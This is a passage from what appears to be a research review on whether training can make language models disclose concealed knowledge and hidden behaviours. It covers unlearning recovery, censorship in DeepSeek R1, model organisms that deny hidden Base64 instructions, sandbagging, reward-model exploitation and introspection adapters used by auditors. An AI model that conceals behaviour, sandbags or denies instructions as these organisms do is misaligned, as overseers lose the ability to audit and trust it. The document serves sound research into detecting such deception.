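Retraining both models cancels out the benefit of practice with the question format. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. This rate slightly overstates the effect of retraining, because correct guesses count towards both models' accuracies. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 70% after retraining, which would have restored roughly 82% of the accuracy above chance.

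Recovery was still high in one dataset where the retraining facts and the test facts came from different academic subjects. The unlearning had covered both subjects, so retraining on one apparently undid something common to both. For the company model, the equivalent would be training it on honest answers about its suppliers and finding that it also disclosed its debts.

The results were very different for the invented birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, that means an accuracy of at most about 35%, hardly better than that of a model that had never learned them. Censored models resemble the first case and the secret-keeping model organisms resemble the second, so the amount of data needed for one kind may not be a reliable estimate for the other.

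The birth years may have been lost altogether. In a further test, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so that the facts would survive. They also trained the model to keep answering correctly about other invented people, which should make it hide some birth years individually. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. Even when the hiding was selective, the facts did not seem to need restoring one by one. Deeb and Roger expect retraining to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, but they found no sign of such hiding with the unlearning methods they tested.

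*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports a similar effect with text. Retraining models on removed passages that did not contain a certain keyword led them to produce the keyword again. In one test, success declined after about 40 training steps, which also suggests that more training is not always better.

### Creating several switches on purpose

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that recovery is this easy because ordinary unlearning adds a single "inhibitor" that suppresses all the removed facts at once. Retraining on any of those facts would then weaken the inhibitor for all of them, as in the one-switch case from the toy model. They tested this idea by trying to build several inhibitors.

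The facts are split into groups A, B and C. The first stage of training suppresses A and keeps B and C available, the second suppresses A and B and keeps C available, and the third suppresses all three. Each stage should add one inhibitor, leaving A under three, B under two and C under one. Retraining on C should then remove only the last inhibitor and leave A and B suppressed, while retraining on A should remove all three inhibitors and restore every group.

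The results on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge largely fit this prediction. After retraining on C, accuracy on A rose to 43% with ordinary unlearning but was only 26%, about the level of guessing, with layered unlearning. Layering gave no protection in the other direction, where retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 50% with layered unlearning and 45% with ordinary unlearning. A second unlearning method gave weaker protection that worked partly in both directions.

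The number of switches can therefore depend on how a model learned to conceal. A developer who trains a model to deny some subjects, then adds others in separate rounds while checking that the rest still works, might create layers without intending to. In that case, training on examples about a subject would reverse more concealment the earlier the model had learned to conceal that subject.

The format of the retraining data also mattered. When Qian and colleagues retrained on ordinary text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on A after retraining on C rose from 26% to 36%. Targeted honesty data may work better if they include documents that state the concealed facts as well as answers to direct questions. Layering becomes difficult to maintain as the number of groups grows, because the training has to keep every pair of groups apart, so hundreds of layers seem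 unlikely.

### Is it the subject or the form of the question?

Targeted examples may share both their subject and their form with the test questions. The company model's training facts and test facts are about the same company, and many may also answer the same kind of question, such as "Who supplies this part?" Yoon and colleagues separated the two influences using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They trained a Llama 2 model to forget ten of these authors and tested whether it could give their full names again.

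One retraining set contained other questions about the ten authors whose names the model had forgotten, such as where they were born, with answers that included their names. The other set contained requests for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second set was consistently better at restoring the forgotten names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on the first set restored none of them, while retraining on the second began to restore them within a few updates.

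Some of the value of targeted examples may therefore come from the form of the questions. A developer can supply that form without knowing any concealed facts, for instance by training the model to name other companies' suppliers. This could considerably reduce the number of targeted facts needed. But training on 20 honest answers about suppliers would then do little to make the model answer honestly about debts. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, the retraining and test questions shared a format, which may account for part of the recovery between subjects.

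It is unclear how far this carries over to denial. The unlearning was never meant to remove the other authors' names, so it had probably damaged the model's general ability to answer that kind of question, and practice repaired it. A model that denies only the company's facts can already name other companies' suppliers, so, as with the trivia questions, it would learn little from practicing this. The split-half experiment could settle this with two more sets of runs, one on questions of the same form about other companies and one on questions of a different form about the same company.

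Yoon and colleagues also found that rephrasing the facts in many ways before unlearning made them harder to recover. By analogy, a model that learned to deny a fact under many different phrasings should need more, or more varied, honest examples than one that learned to refuse a few fixed questions.

### A dose curve for censorship

For a subject like those in this report, the most complete measurements of how the number of examples matters come from training a model to conceal. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. On 200 other questions about Taiwan, the model censored 82% of its answers after training with ten censored examples and 95.5% after training with 30. Censorship also spread to other politically sensitive subjects, but less strongly.

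The formula from the toy model, $G \approx n/\ln(1/s)$, roughly estimates how many separate groups these questions form. Ten examples left 18% of the answers uncensored, which suggests about six groups. Thirty left 4.5%, which suggests about ten. The rising estimate suggests the groups are unequal in size.

The study also compared ten randomly chosen examples with ten chosen to cover different aspects of Taiwan. The varied set led to 84.5% censorship instead of 82%, a difference of five answers out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. Using the same refusal sentence in all ten examples had a larger effect, raising censorship to 98.5%. Honest answers can't be this uniform because each has to state a different fact, so training a model to be honest may well take more examples than training it to refuse.

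The one large data point on removing concealment reveals little about how much data is needed. The company Perplexity AI collected 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, or roughly 130 per topic, and used them to train a version of R1 called R1-1776. When *R1dacted* tested this version on 10,030 prompts that the original had censored, it gave no censored answers. This much data was enough, but probably far more than necessary, because *R1dacted* obtained uncensored answers to almost 98% of the same prompts without any training, by starting the original model's reasoning with a phrase such as "Okay, the user is asking".

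Even 40,000 prompts may leave some of the censorship in place. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 and found that storing its weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, made it refuse ten groups of topics that the uncompressed model answered.

### Self-reports trained on a model's own data

An auditor may have the data that gave a model its hidden behaviour but not know what the model learned from it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use up to 500 rows of the model's original fine-tuning data to train a low-rank adapter that makes the model describe its own behaviour. These targeted examples contain no honest answers.

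The method first compares the model's internal activity on these rows with its activity on the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with the hidden behaviour. The adapter then trains on 37 general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds, with answers that begin by saying yes. Training rewards internal activity in this direction while the model answers, and another term keeps the model from carrying out the behaviour instead of describing it.

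Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this on seven Qwen3-14B models with hidden behaviours and one control, asking each of 100 questions five times. With the new method, at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour for 66% of the questions on average, compared with 39% for an existing adapter trained once on many other models. However, 29% of all the new method's answers described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% for the existing adapter.

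The reports did not simply repeat the training data. One model was trained to switch to French when it saw a certain marker. Its reports were rare early in training, even though the adapter used the same data, and became common only once the model had learned to switch. Another model was trained only to answer trivia questions falsely, but many of its reports described a general tendency to say untrue things, which it did have. However, human raters agreed with only about 30% of the automated judge's decisions that a report was this general.

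Each model needs its own adapter, so only the procedure carries over to a new model. Repeating the procedure on four Gemma models gave an average of 62%. Kutsyk and Zieliński chose the ceiling of 500 rows and report no results for other numbers, so far fewer might be enough.

The comparison with concealed facts is also loose, because these models had hidden behaviours but no separate training to deny them. The reports usually failed to identify the condition that triggers the behaviour, and often contained an invented one. The method would add little for the company model, because an auditor with its training data could read the 100 facts there. It is more useful when a model has learned something that is not stated in its data.

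### Honesty lost in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make models less honest as a side effect. After training on specialised questions and answers, a model often makes up answers to questions it would previously have declined. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found that such a model still distinguishes internally between questions it can and can't answer. A probe trained on the original model's activity also worked well on the fine-tuned one. Ordinary training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the lost honesty within 60 updates.

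The paper's own method needs fewer examples because it does not train the model. It uses 128 honesty examples and 128 examples from the specialised task to find the neurons that matter for honesty, contribute little to the task, and changed a lot during fine-tuning. It resets these neurons to their values from before fine-tuning and adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. On average over five tests, it matched or slightly outperformed training methods that used 3,000 to 9,000 examples. Using more than about 128 examples of each kind added little.

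Shi and colleagues put the overall gain at about a third of the lost honesty, so the model had not fully recovered when its improvement flattened. The 3,000 to 9,000 examples used for comparison may be more than honesty alone requires, because the researchers chose those numbers for the best balance between honesty and performance on the specialised task.

The honesty examples would harm the company model because they train a model to answer that it doesn't know, which is the false answer the company model already gives. The method could be useful with different examples if a developer still has the weights from before the concealment training. An outside auditor usually doesn't have those weights.

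### Comparing the curves

| Study | What the model hid or lost | Examples | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Skill at long tasks | 1–4 | Most of the hidden performance |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Multiple-choice knowledge | A few hundred | Most of the hidden performance |
| Deeb and Roger | Facts from original training | 628 | At least 88% recovery |
| Deeb and Roger | Facts from fine-tuning | 628 | Below 35% for two of three methods |
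| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Knowledge of its own behaviour | Up to 500 rows | Correct report on 66% of questions |
| Shi and colleagues | Admissions of ignorance | 128, plus 128 from the task | About a third of the loss recovered |

Of these studies, only the ones on password-locked models and lost honesty measured results with several different numbers of examples. Their curves flatten early, after about four examples for long tasks, a few hundred for multiple-choice knowledge, and about 128 for admissions of ignorance. The censorship curve, which runs in the opposite direction, was nearly flat by 30 examples.

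Testing a single dose reveals little about how many switches there are. The 88% recovery after retraining on 628 facts would fit one switch that flipped early, with the remaining 12% lost to damage from the unlearning. It would also fit about 300 switches, each controlling two or three facts. Retraining on only ten facts would help distinguish these explanations, because one easily flipped switch would still give about 88% recovery, while 300 switches would give only about 3%. The transfer between academic subjects favours a shared switch, because a group of two or three related facts would rarely span subjects.

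Overall, these results suggest a few shared mechanisms more than a separate one for each fact. Locked skills came back across domains, even with separate passwords, and unlearned facts came back across subjects. The clearest case of several mechanisms is the one Qian and colleagues built deliberately. These results are more encouraging than the evidence from lie detectors, which transferred poorly between kinds of lie. The two sets of evidence are compatible if one course of training tends to produce one mechanism, since the unlearned facts shared a single course of training, while the lies came from many different settings.

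The evidence on variety is thin. Examples covering more aspects of Taiwan made no clear difference, and examples from one area of mathematics worked as well as examples from all of them. Matching the form of the test questions mattered more than matching their subject, at least for the invented authors. So a developer with a limited number of known facts should probably use them to cover different kinds of question before adding more of the same kind.

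The most useful next measurement would be to run Deeb and Roger's experiment with 4, 16 and 64 retraining facts on a model that has learned to deny the facts instead of forgetting them. This would give the first real curve of how the reversal of trained concealment depends on the number of retraining facts. It would take little extra work, because the experiment already has independent facts, a held-out set and a check for leakage.

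## Did the training reveal the secret or erase it?

A rise in confessions after honesty training counts as a success only if the model still has the behaviour it is confessing to. Basani, Tan and Li checked this on their hidden-instruction model, a Llama 3.3 70B that follows instructions written in Base64 and denies receiving them. They found that honesty training had mostly removed the hidden behaviour, when its purpose was to make the model admit to it.

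### Confessions without the behaviour

Basani and colleagues tested the model on 400 new prompts, 176 with a hidden instruction and 224 without. Before honesty training, it followed the instruction in 143 of the 176 cases (81.25%) and confessed in one (0.56%). After training on the 770 examples from *Spilling the Beans*, it followed the instruction in only 14 cases (7.95%) but confessed in 103 (58.52%), so at least 89 of those confessions came after replies that had not followed the hidden instruction. It also confessed on 62 of the 224 prompts without a hidden instruction (27.68%).

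Training on ordinary chat caused a similar collapse in obedience, so the damage did not depend on the training being about honesty. Training on 500 samples from Alpaca, about 0.1% of the 478,000 used to build the model, cut obedience from 81.8% to about 8%, and it did not really recover with 4,000 samples. The generic honesty data from Wang and colleagues at Anthropic also reduced obedience, to 12.5% after 4,000 samples.

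In one of the more encouraging results on generic honesty data, Wang and colleagues raised average honesty from 27% to 52%. Their tests included models with hidden instructions, but they did not report whether those models still followed the instructions after honesty training. Some of the gain may have come from models that had stopped following their instructions and so had nothing left to conceal.

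Basani and colleagues tried two remedies on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Varying the adapter rank from 8 to 256 did not prevent the collapse, and at rank 256 the model confessed on 53.1% of clean prompts. They also merged the adapter holding the hidden behaviour into the model's weights and trained honesty in a new adapter. Obedience still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%, so the collapse did not happen simply because both rounds of training changed the same small set of adapter weights.

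Self-report training also made the model's replies abnormally short. When asked to expand the sentence "It changed my life", with a hidden instruction to answer in Russian, it replied "That was a lie." Such short replies leave little room to follow an instruction about style. This may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because training on ordinary chat caused about as large a drop and does not teach the model to reply so briefly.

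Another experiment used a model trained never to say "smile". After training on 4,000 samples of ordinary chat, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts that naturally called for it. This shows only that the model stopped avoiding the word, though Basani and colleagues count it as forgetting. In the guessing game, the secret is which word the model has in mind, and the model conceals it by avoiding that word. Testing whether the secret survived would require asking for hints and checking whether they still pointed to "smile".

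### Were the confessions false?

The 89 confessions without obedience might still be honest, because a model could truthfully report an instruction that it saw but did not follow. The hidden instruction is in the prompt, so further training cannot remove it. *Spilling the Beans* applied the same standard to its own results, counting an admission as true if the prompt contained a hidden objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. By that standard, all 103 confessions on prompts with the hidden instruction were true, and only the 62 on clean prompts were false.

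A model that said yes at random would confess equally often on both kinds of prompt. The actual difference is 58.5 − 27.7 = 30.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the confessions do depend on whether an instruction is there. Suppose the model notices the instruction in a share $p$ of cases and says yes out of habit in 27.7% of the others. Then

$$p + 0.277(1 - p) = 0.585,$$

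which gives $p \approx 0.43$. On this estimate, the model noticed the instruction in about 75 of the 176 prompts.

But noticing an instruction is much less than disclosing it, which would mean saying something like "the string tells me to answer in Polish". The Base64 string sits inside a conspicuous marker, so a model could say yes because the prompt looks odd, without having decoded anything. Some follow-up questions also asked whether the model had followed an encrypted directive, and a yes to that is false if it had not. The confessions often didn't answer the question either. When asked whether it was operating under a side-objective, the model replied "Yes, my last answer was not the truth", the sort of sentence it had learned from the self-report examples.

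How much an auditor can learn from a yes depends on the ratio between the two confession rates:

| Model and honesty data | Confesses when something is hidden | Confesses when nothing is hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, self-report data (*Spilling the Beans*) | About 96% | At most 1% | Over 90 |
| Hidden-instruction Llama, self-report data | 58.5% | 27.7% | 2.1 |
| Hidden-instruction Llama, generic honesty data | 89.8% | 51.8% | 1.7 |

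Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden instruction. A confession would raise that estimate to about 91% with the first ratio, 19% with the second and 16% with the third. The generic honesty data produced the most confessions from the Llama model, but they were the least informative.

Basani and colleagues emphasise that the model rarely both obeyed and confessed. After training on 4,000 samples of generic honesty data, it did both on about 11.9% of the 176 prompts (21 prompts). But it obeyed on only 12.5% of them (22 prompts), so it confessed in all but one of the cases where it obeyed. That is more encouraging than the 11.9% figure alone, though it would be more so if the model had not also confessed on half of the clean prompts.

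### Why some secrets survive and others don't

In *Spilling the Beans*, GPT-4.1 completed its hidden tasks 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, and the same kind of training did not significantly change these rates. This is probably because the prompt stated the objective in plain language, which GPT-4.1 could follow without special training. In contrast, the Llama model had learned to follow Base64 instructions from 43,000 examples, and further training could undo that.

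One of the researchers behind the original secret-keeping models told Basani and colleagues that the forgetting was not surprising. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train on something else, which is called catastrophic forgetting. An inserted secret is very specific and doesn't help a model predict ordinary chat, so nothing in the new training preserves it. The researcher expected a model to retain an edited belief better, where training changes an existing belief.

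Basani tested this on a model that had learned the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers reflecting the claim fell from 77% to 29% on 48 questions. In a second version, which had learned the claim from text that negated it, the share fell from 75% to 31%. Both versions therefore kept about 40% of the original effect, compared with 10% for the hidden-instruction behaviour. But the Sheeran model was a Qwen model and the hidden-instruction model was a Llama, and Basani suspects this explains much of the difference.

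Teaching the secret through invented documents did not protect it either, although researchers often expect documents to change beliefs more deeply than sample conversations do. Basani tested a model that had learned from such documents to flatter users. It flattered them in 22 of 25 replies before self-report training and in none afterwards. Its confessions rose from one to four, all of which Basani counted as false. When asked what year the Berlin Wall fell, it answered only "1985", which was wrong and did not flatter the user. Training on ordinary chat had very similar effects.

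If durability depends on how a model learned something, facts from its original training should last longest, because many texts will have reinforced them. Deeb and Roger's unlearning results fit this: retraining recovered facts from original training far better than facts from fine-tuning. Erasure is therefore less of a concern for the results on censored Chinese models than for those on hidden instructions. The experiments on the Chinese models also measured correct statements of fact, which a model cannot make if training has erased the secret.

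Another possibility is that Alpaca does unusual damage because a different model wrote its replies. The researcher who proposed the distinction between inserted and edited knowledge suggested training the Sheeran model on its own replies to the same prompts instead, since its weights would have to change less. This explanation seems weak for the hidden-instruction model. That model had already trained on 430,000 samples of Alpaca chat, so the style of the replies can't have been new to it.

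A related experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, suggests that training on a model's own replies protects its abilities but not the behaviour a researcher has installed. They studied Qwen3-32B models trained on replies by Claude that apply a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to harm people to preserve itself. This training lowered scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Further training on Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions restored the scores but eroded the trained behaviour. When they mixed the same kind of data into the training from the start, the model kept the behaviour and most of its ability.

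The order of training seems to matter in the same way for the hidden-instruction model. It learned its behaviour from a mix that was about nine-tenths ordinary chat, then lost it after 500 samples of chat alone. A researcher could perhaps preserve a secret during honesty training by mixing in examples where the model uses the secret but none where it denies having one. That would work only for model organisms, because a developer looking for an unknown secret has no such examples.

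### False confessions from models with nothing to hide

Some of the false confessions may not come from honesty training. Cooney and colleagues put yes/no questions to the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything. It falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and 3 of 11 about deliberate underperformance. On four sets of 40 questions about AuditBench behaviours, such as inventing references, the rate was 17.5% to 20%. It also answered inconsistently, saying yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret objective".

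Other models did much better. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions on the 11 questions about underperformance, while the small Llama 3.1 8B made six. Two Qwen models made at most one false confession on each set of 40 AuditBench questions. The choice of base model can therefore matter a lot, and much of the research on trained concealment has used Llama 3.3 70B.

Training a Llama model to deny its secret may also suppress this habit of saying yes. Basani and colleagues found no false confessions on 500 ordinary prompts before self-report training and 6% afterwards. The 27.7% on clean test prompts is close to what Cooney and colleagues found in the untouched model. Honesty training might simply have removed the learned denial and let the old habit return. This is only a guess, because the two teams asked different questions, but running the untouched model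 through Basani's test would check it.

A model can also confess correctly by accident. Cooney and colleagues questioned a Llama model with a real hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model said it had a hidden objective. But it also said it had a secret objective to take over the world, which it did not have, and it answered no to most specific questions about its real one. Scoring only the first question would make this model look honest and self-aware.

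### Models with verified beliefs

Researchers need evidence beyond a model's answers to tell whether it has lost a secret or is still concealing it. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that determining what a model believes is difficult at best, and that its behaviour may not be enough even in principle. A model trained to call the sky green might still believe that the sky is blue, might have changed its belief, or might be saying so as a reflex.

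The 13 models from Cooney and colleagues help answer this question because they write out their reasoning before they respond. The researchers described each hidden behaviour in a system prompt and had a Qwen model respond to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers then trained Qwen on them without the prompt. When asked for the user's gender, one of the resulting models writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies knowing it in its visible answer.

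Because the training included the reasoning, the model might have learned only to write such sentences. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested it on new tasks that call for the belief without mentioning it. One asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Models that deliberately fail at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. By comparison, the earlier female-user model from Cywiński and colleagues assumed the user was male in 23% of cases.

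With these models, a researcher could check after every round of honesty training whether the secret still appeared in the reasoning and affected translations. If it did, a denial would be concealment. If it had disappeared from both, the denial would probably be true. However, honesty training could change what the model writes in its reasoning without changing its belief, so the check is not conclusive. Even a verified belief may not last, and these models may be as fragile as the others.

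Lie detectors are not yet a substitute. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, scoring each by the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50. Typical scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

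### Damage and leaks before honesty training

Some model organisms reveal their secrets without any honesty training. A team at the research group Arcadia Alignment describes this in *your model organisms might be fried* (2026). Several AuditBench models had learned their behaviours from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and its maker, Nexus. Of 18,584 replies from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned one of these names. The team examined 300 of those replies and judged that in 41% the reference was unrelated to the prompt. About half of that 41% also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is typical, roughly 3% of all the replies revealed the secret unprompted.

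One of AuditBench's creators replied to the team that the main results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but accepted that the hidden behaviours were too conspicuous for testing auditors. In any case, a study should measure how often a model leaks its secret before crediting honesty training with revealing it.

General damage to the model can also look like erasure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that both show their trained behaviour 71% of the time, but one chats normally while the other repeats itself when asked ordinary questions. If honesty training had a similar effect, the model might fail to use its secret because it had become bad at most tasks, not because it had lost the secret. Testing it on unrelated tasks of similar difficulty would help to distinguish damage from erasure.

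### True and false training labels

Even if the secret survives training and the model states it correctly, honesty may not be the reason. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a July 2026 experiment in which true and false guesses about an author's gender reduced censorship equally.

The guesses came from Qwen 2.5 32B, which was wrong on 29% of 400 blog posts. The researchers trained one copy of the model on its correct guesses and another on its wrong ones. They trained two more copies on the 284 correct guesses, reversing the final answers for one of them.

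On the questions about censored topics, all four copies followed the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. Gemma 3 27B gave the same result.

The labels may have made no difference because the model could not detect that its wrong guesses were wrong. The researchers therefore compiled 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender, choosing cases where the model seemed able to detect the error. A probe of its internal activity recovered the right gender in 74% of them. Training on these arguments increased the government framing but did not change the model's honesty under pressure on the MASK benchmark. So labels can matter when the model can detect that they are false, but the effect here was small and came from very few examples.

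Training on false labels is a stricter control than training on ordinary chat because it keeps the subject, the format and most of the wording the same. For self-report training, the equivalent would be to train a second model on examples that deny the errors admitted in the first model's examples. In *Spilling the Beans*, reversing a tenth of the admissions reduced disclosure, which is some evidence that labels matter in that setting.

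### What a valid count of examples needs

To count how many examples it takes to reverse concealment, a researcher first has to separate survival from confession. Let $S$ be the share of held-out secrets that the model still has after training, and $C$ the share of those surviving secrets that it discloses. The disclosure rate is then

$$D = S \times C.$$

We count obeying an instruction as having the secret and answering yes as disclosing it. For the hidden-instruction model after generic honesty training, $S$ is then 22 out of 176 and $C$ is 21 out of 22, so $D$ is 11.9%, while the raw confession rate is 89.8%. Targeted examples could raise $C$ a little further, but they could not raise $D$ above 12.5%, because the model no longer has the secret in the other 154 cases. For any higher target, the required number of examples $n^*$ does not exist.

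Measuring $S$ requires tasks in which the model must use the secret without being asked for it, such as the French translations. A model that fails these tasks may still have the secret in a weakened form. The method from Kane and colleagues could help check for this. A model that relearns its hidden behaviour no faster than one that never had it has probably lost it. For most behaviours, the method separated models from their controls best when training changed only 3–10% of a model's parameters. Cooney and colleagues warn that the training data for such a test must not teach the secret again.

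The false-confession rate should be measured on a clean model, one that never had the secret but has gone through the same honesty training. Testing the concealing model on clean prompts is not enough, because it may respond to them differently from a model with nothing to conceal. Asking what the secret is, and not only whether there is one, reduces the problem of false confessions.

The last measurement is the same $D$ after training on an equal amount of ordinary chat data. In Basani's experiments, the hidden-instruction model both obeyed and confessed in about 4.4% of cases after chat data and 11.9% after generic honesty data. Confessions rose by almost 90 points, but by this strict standard only about 7.5 points are clearly due to the honesty data. The figure would be higher if it included reports of instructions that the model saw but did not follow.

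Researchers should repeat all four measurements at each number of examples, because adding examples can lower survival while raising confession. If $S$ falls faster than $C$ rises, the disclosure rate drops. With ordinary chat, nearly all of the loss occurred within the first 500 samples, so an experiment on a similar model would need to start with a few dozen examples to observe the secret before it is lost.

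## Can training on many known hidden behaviours replace data about the unknown one?

When nobody knows what a model is concealing, a developer can install other hidden behaviours in it and train it on honest descriptions of them. If describing hidden behaviours is a general skill, the model may then also describe the unknown one.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried this on a large scale. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model $M$, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with its own low-rank adapter $\Delta_i$ that installs one known behaviour.

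Next, they freeze the copies and train one further adapter, $A$, which all the copies share. The prompts are general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and the desired reply is a first-person description of that copy's behaviour. For a copy that corrupts text it should be correcting, the reply might be "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The training minimises

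$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(M_i, x, y)}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $M_i$ is a copy, $x$ a question, $y$ the right description, and $\oplus$ means adding an adapter to the weights. The loss is the average surprise at the right description, taken over all copies and questions. Only $A$ changes. Since the same $A$ has to work for every copy, it should learn to put into words whatever $\Delta_i$ has added to the weights.

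An adapter trained this way often describes behaviours that the model doesn't have. To reduce these errors, Shenoy and colleagues keep a tenth of the behaviours out of the first stage and collect the adapter's reports on them. Another model scores each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. The researchers pair reports that score at least 7 with reports that score at least two points lower, and train the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring report in each pair. The finished adapter can be attached to any model fine-tuned from the same base model.

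The full training set has 682 copies in eight categories:

| Category | Copies | Example | In the main adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context | Yes |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times | Yes |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling | Yes |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home | Yes |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks | Yes |
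| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert | Yes |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, among harmless quirks | No |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers maths correctly only with a password | No |

The main adapter learned from 598 copies. No category consists of models trained to deny what they do, so any success on such models must come from a more general ability to report behaviour.

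### Results on unseen models

AuditBench scores auditing tools by giving them to an automated investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right, and each model gets 16 runs. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity.

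AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) reports 58.0% for a stronger rival to the adapter, a tool in which a helper model writes many plain-text openings and the audited model continues them without the usual chat format. By that figure, the adapter is one point ahead of a method that needs no training. The investigator reached 35.5% with chat alone, so both tools clearly help.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Text completion reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned theirs from chat transcripts and been penalised for confessing, none of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

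Shenoy and colleagues also scored the adapter's reports without the investigator. At least one report was correct for 50 of the 56 models. This is a generous measure, since an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

The model trained to exploit the biases of reward models is a harder case, with 52 behaviours serving one hidden aim. Over 100 questions, it admitted to 16 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour its training had never directly taught. But it never stated its aim, which was to get high scores from reward models. The adapter had learned to name one behaviour per model, and most of its training descriptions covered what a model does rather than why.

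The result was similar for nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. A second model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. But the guesses described a general willingness to comply with harmful requests and left out the cipher.

For the company model, a comparable report would be "I deny knowing about a certain company". From that, the developer would learn which subject to write targeted examples about, but none of the 100 facts. No one has tested introspection adapters on a model that conceals a body of facts.

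The weakest result concerns Cedar and Oak, the two sandbaggers from the auditing game. Shenoy and colleagues tested them with a seven-category adapter whose training copies included sandbaggers, so it had already been trained on this general kind of behaviour. Of its replies about Cedar and Oak, 33.0% contained a claim of some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of its replies about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The ratio is 2.1, the same as for the hidden-instruction Llama's confessions after self-report training, so a single such reply is weak evidence of sandbagging.

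A hundred replies would be more informative only if the false-alarm rate is similar across models, and the study had few models to check this on. The details were also mostly wrong. A typical reply was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly without a password, which copies the format of the training set. Shenoy and colleagues add that the adapter may have reacted to an incidental feature that sandbagging models share.

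### What the earlier tasks have to cover

The two-domain bounds treat all the source data as one pool. In another branch of learning theory, researchers keep the source tasks separate and study how much they must differ from one another to help with a new one.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, assume that the right answer in every task has the form $f_j(h(x))$. The representation $h$ is common to all tasks and may be complicated, while $f_j$ is a simple rule specific to task $j$. The learner first estimates $h$ from $t$ earlier tasks with $s$ examples each, and then learns only the simple rule for the new task from $n$ examples. Up to constants and logarithms, the extra error on the new task is at most

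$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{ts}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{n}},$$

where $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure the complexity of the possible representations and of the simple rules. With plenty of earlier data the first term vanishes, and the number of new examples depends only on the complexity of the simple rule.

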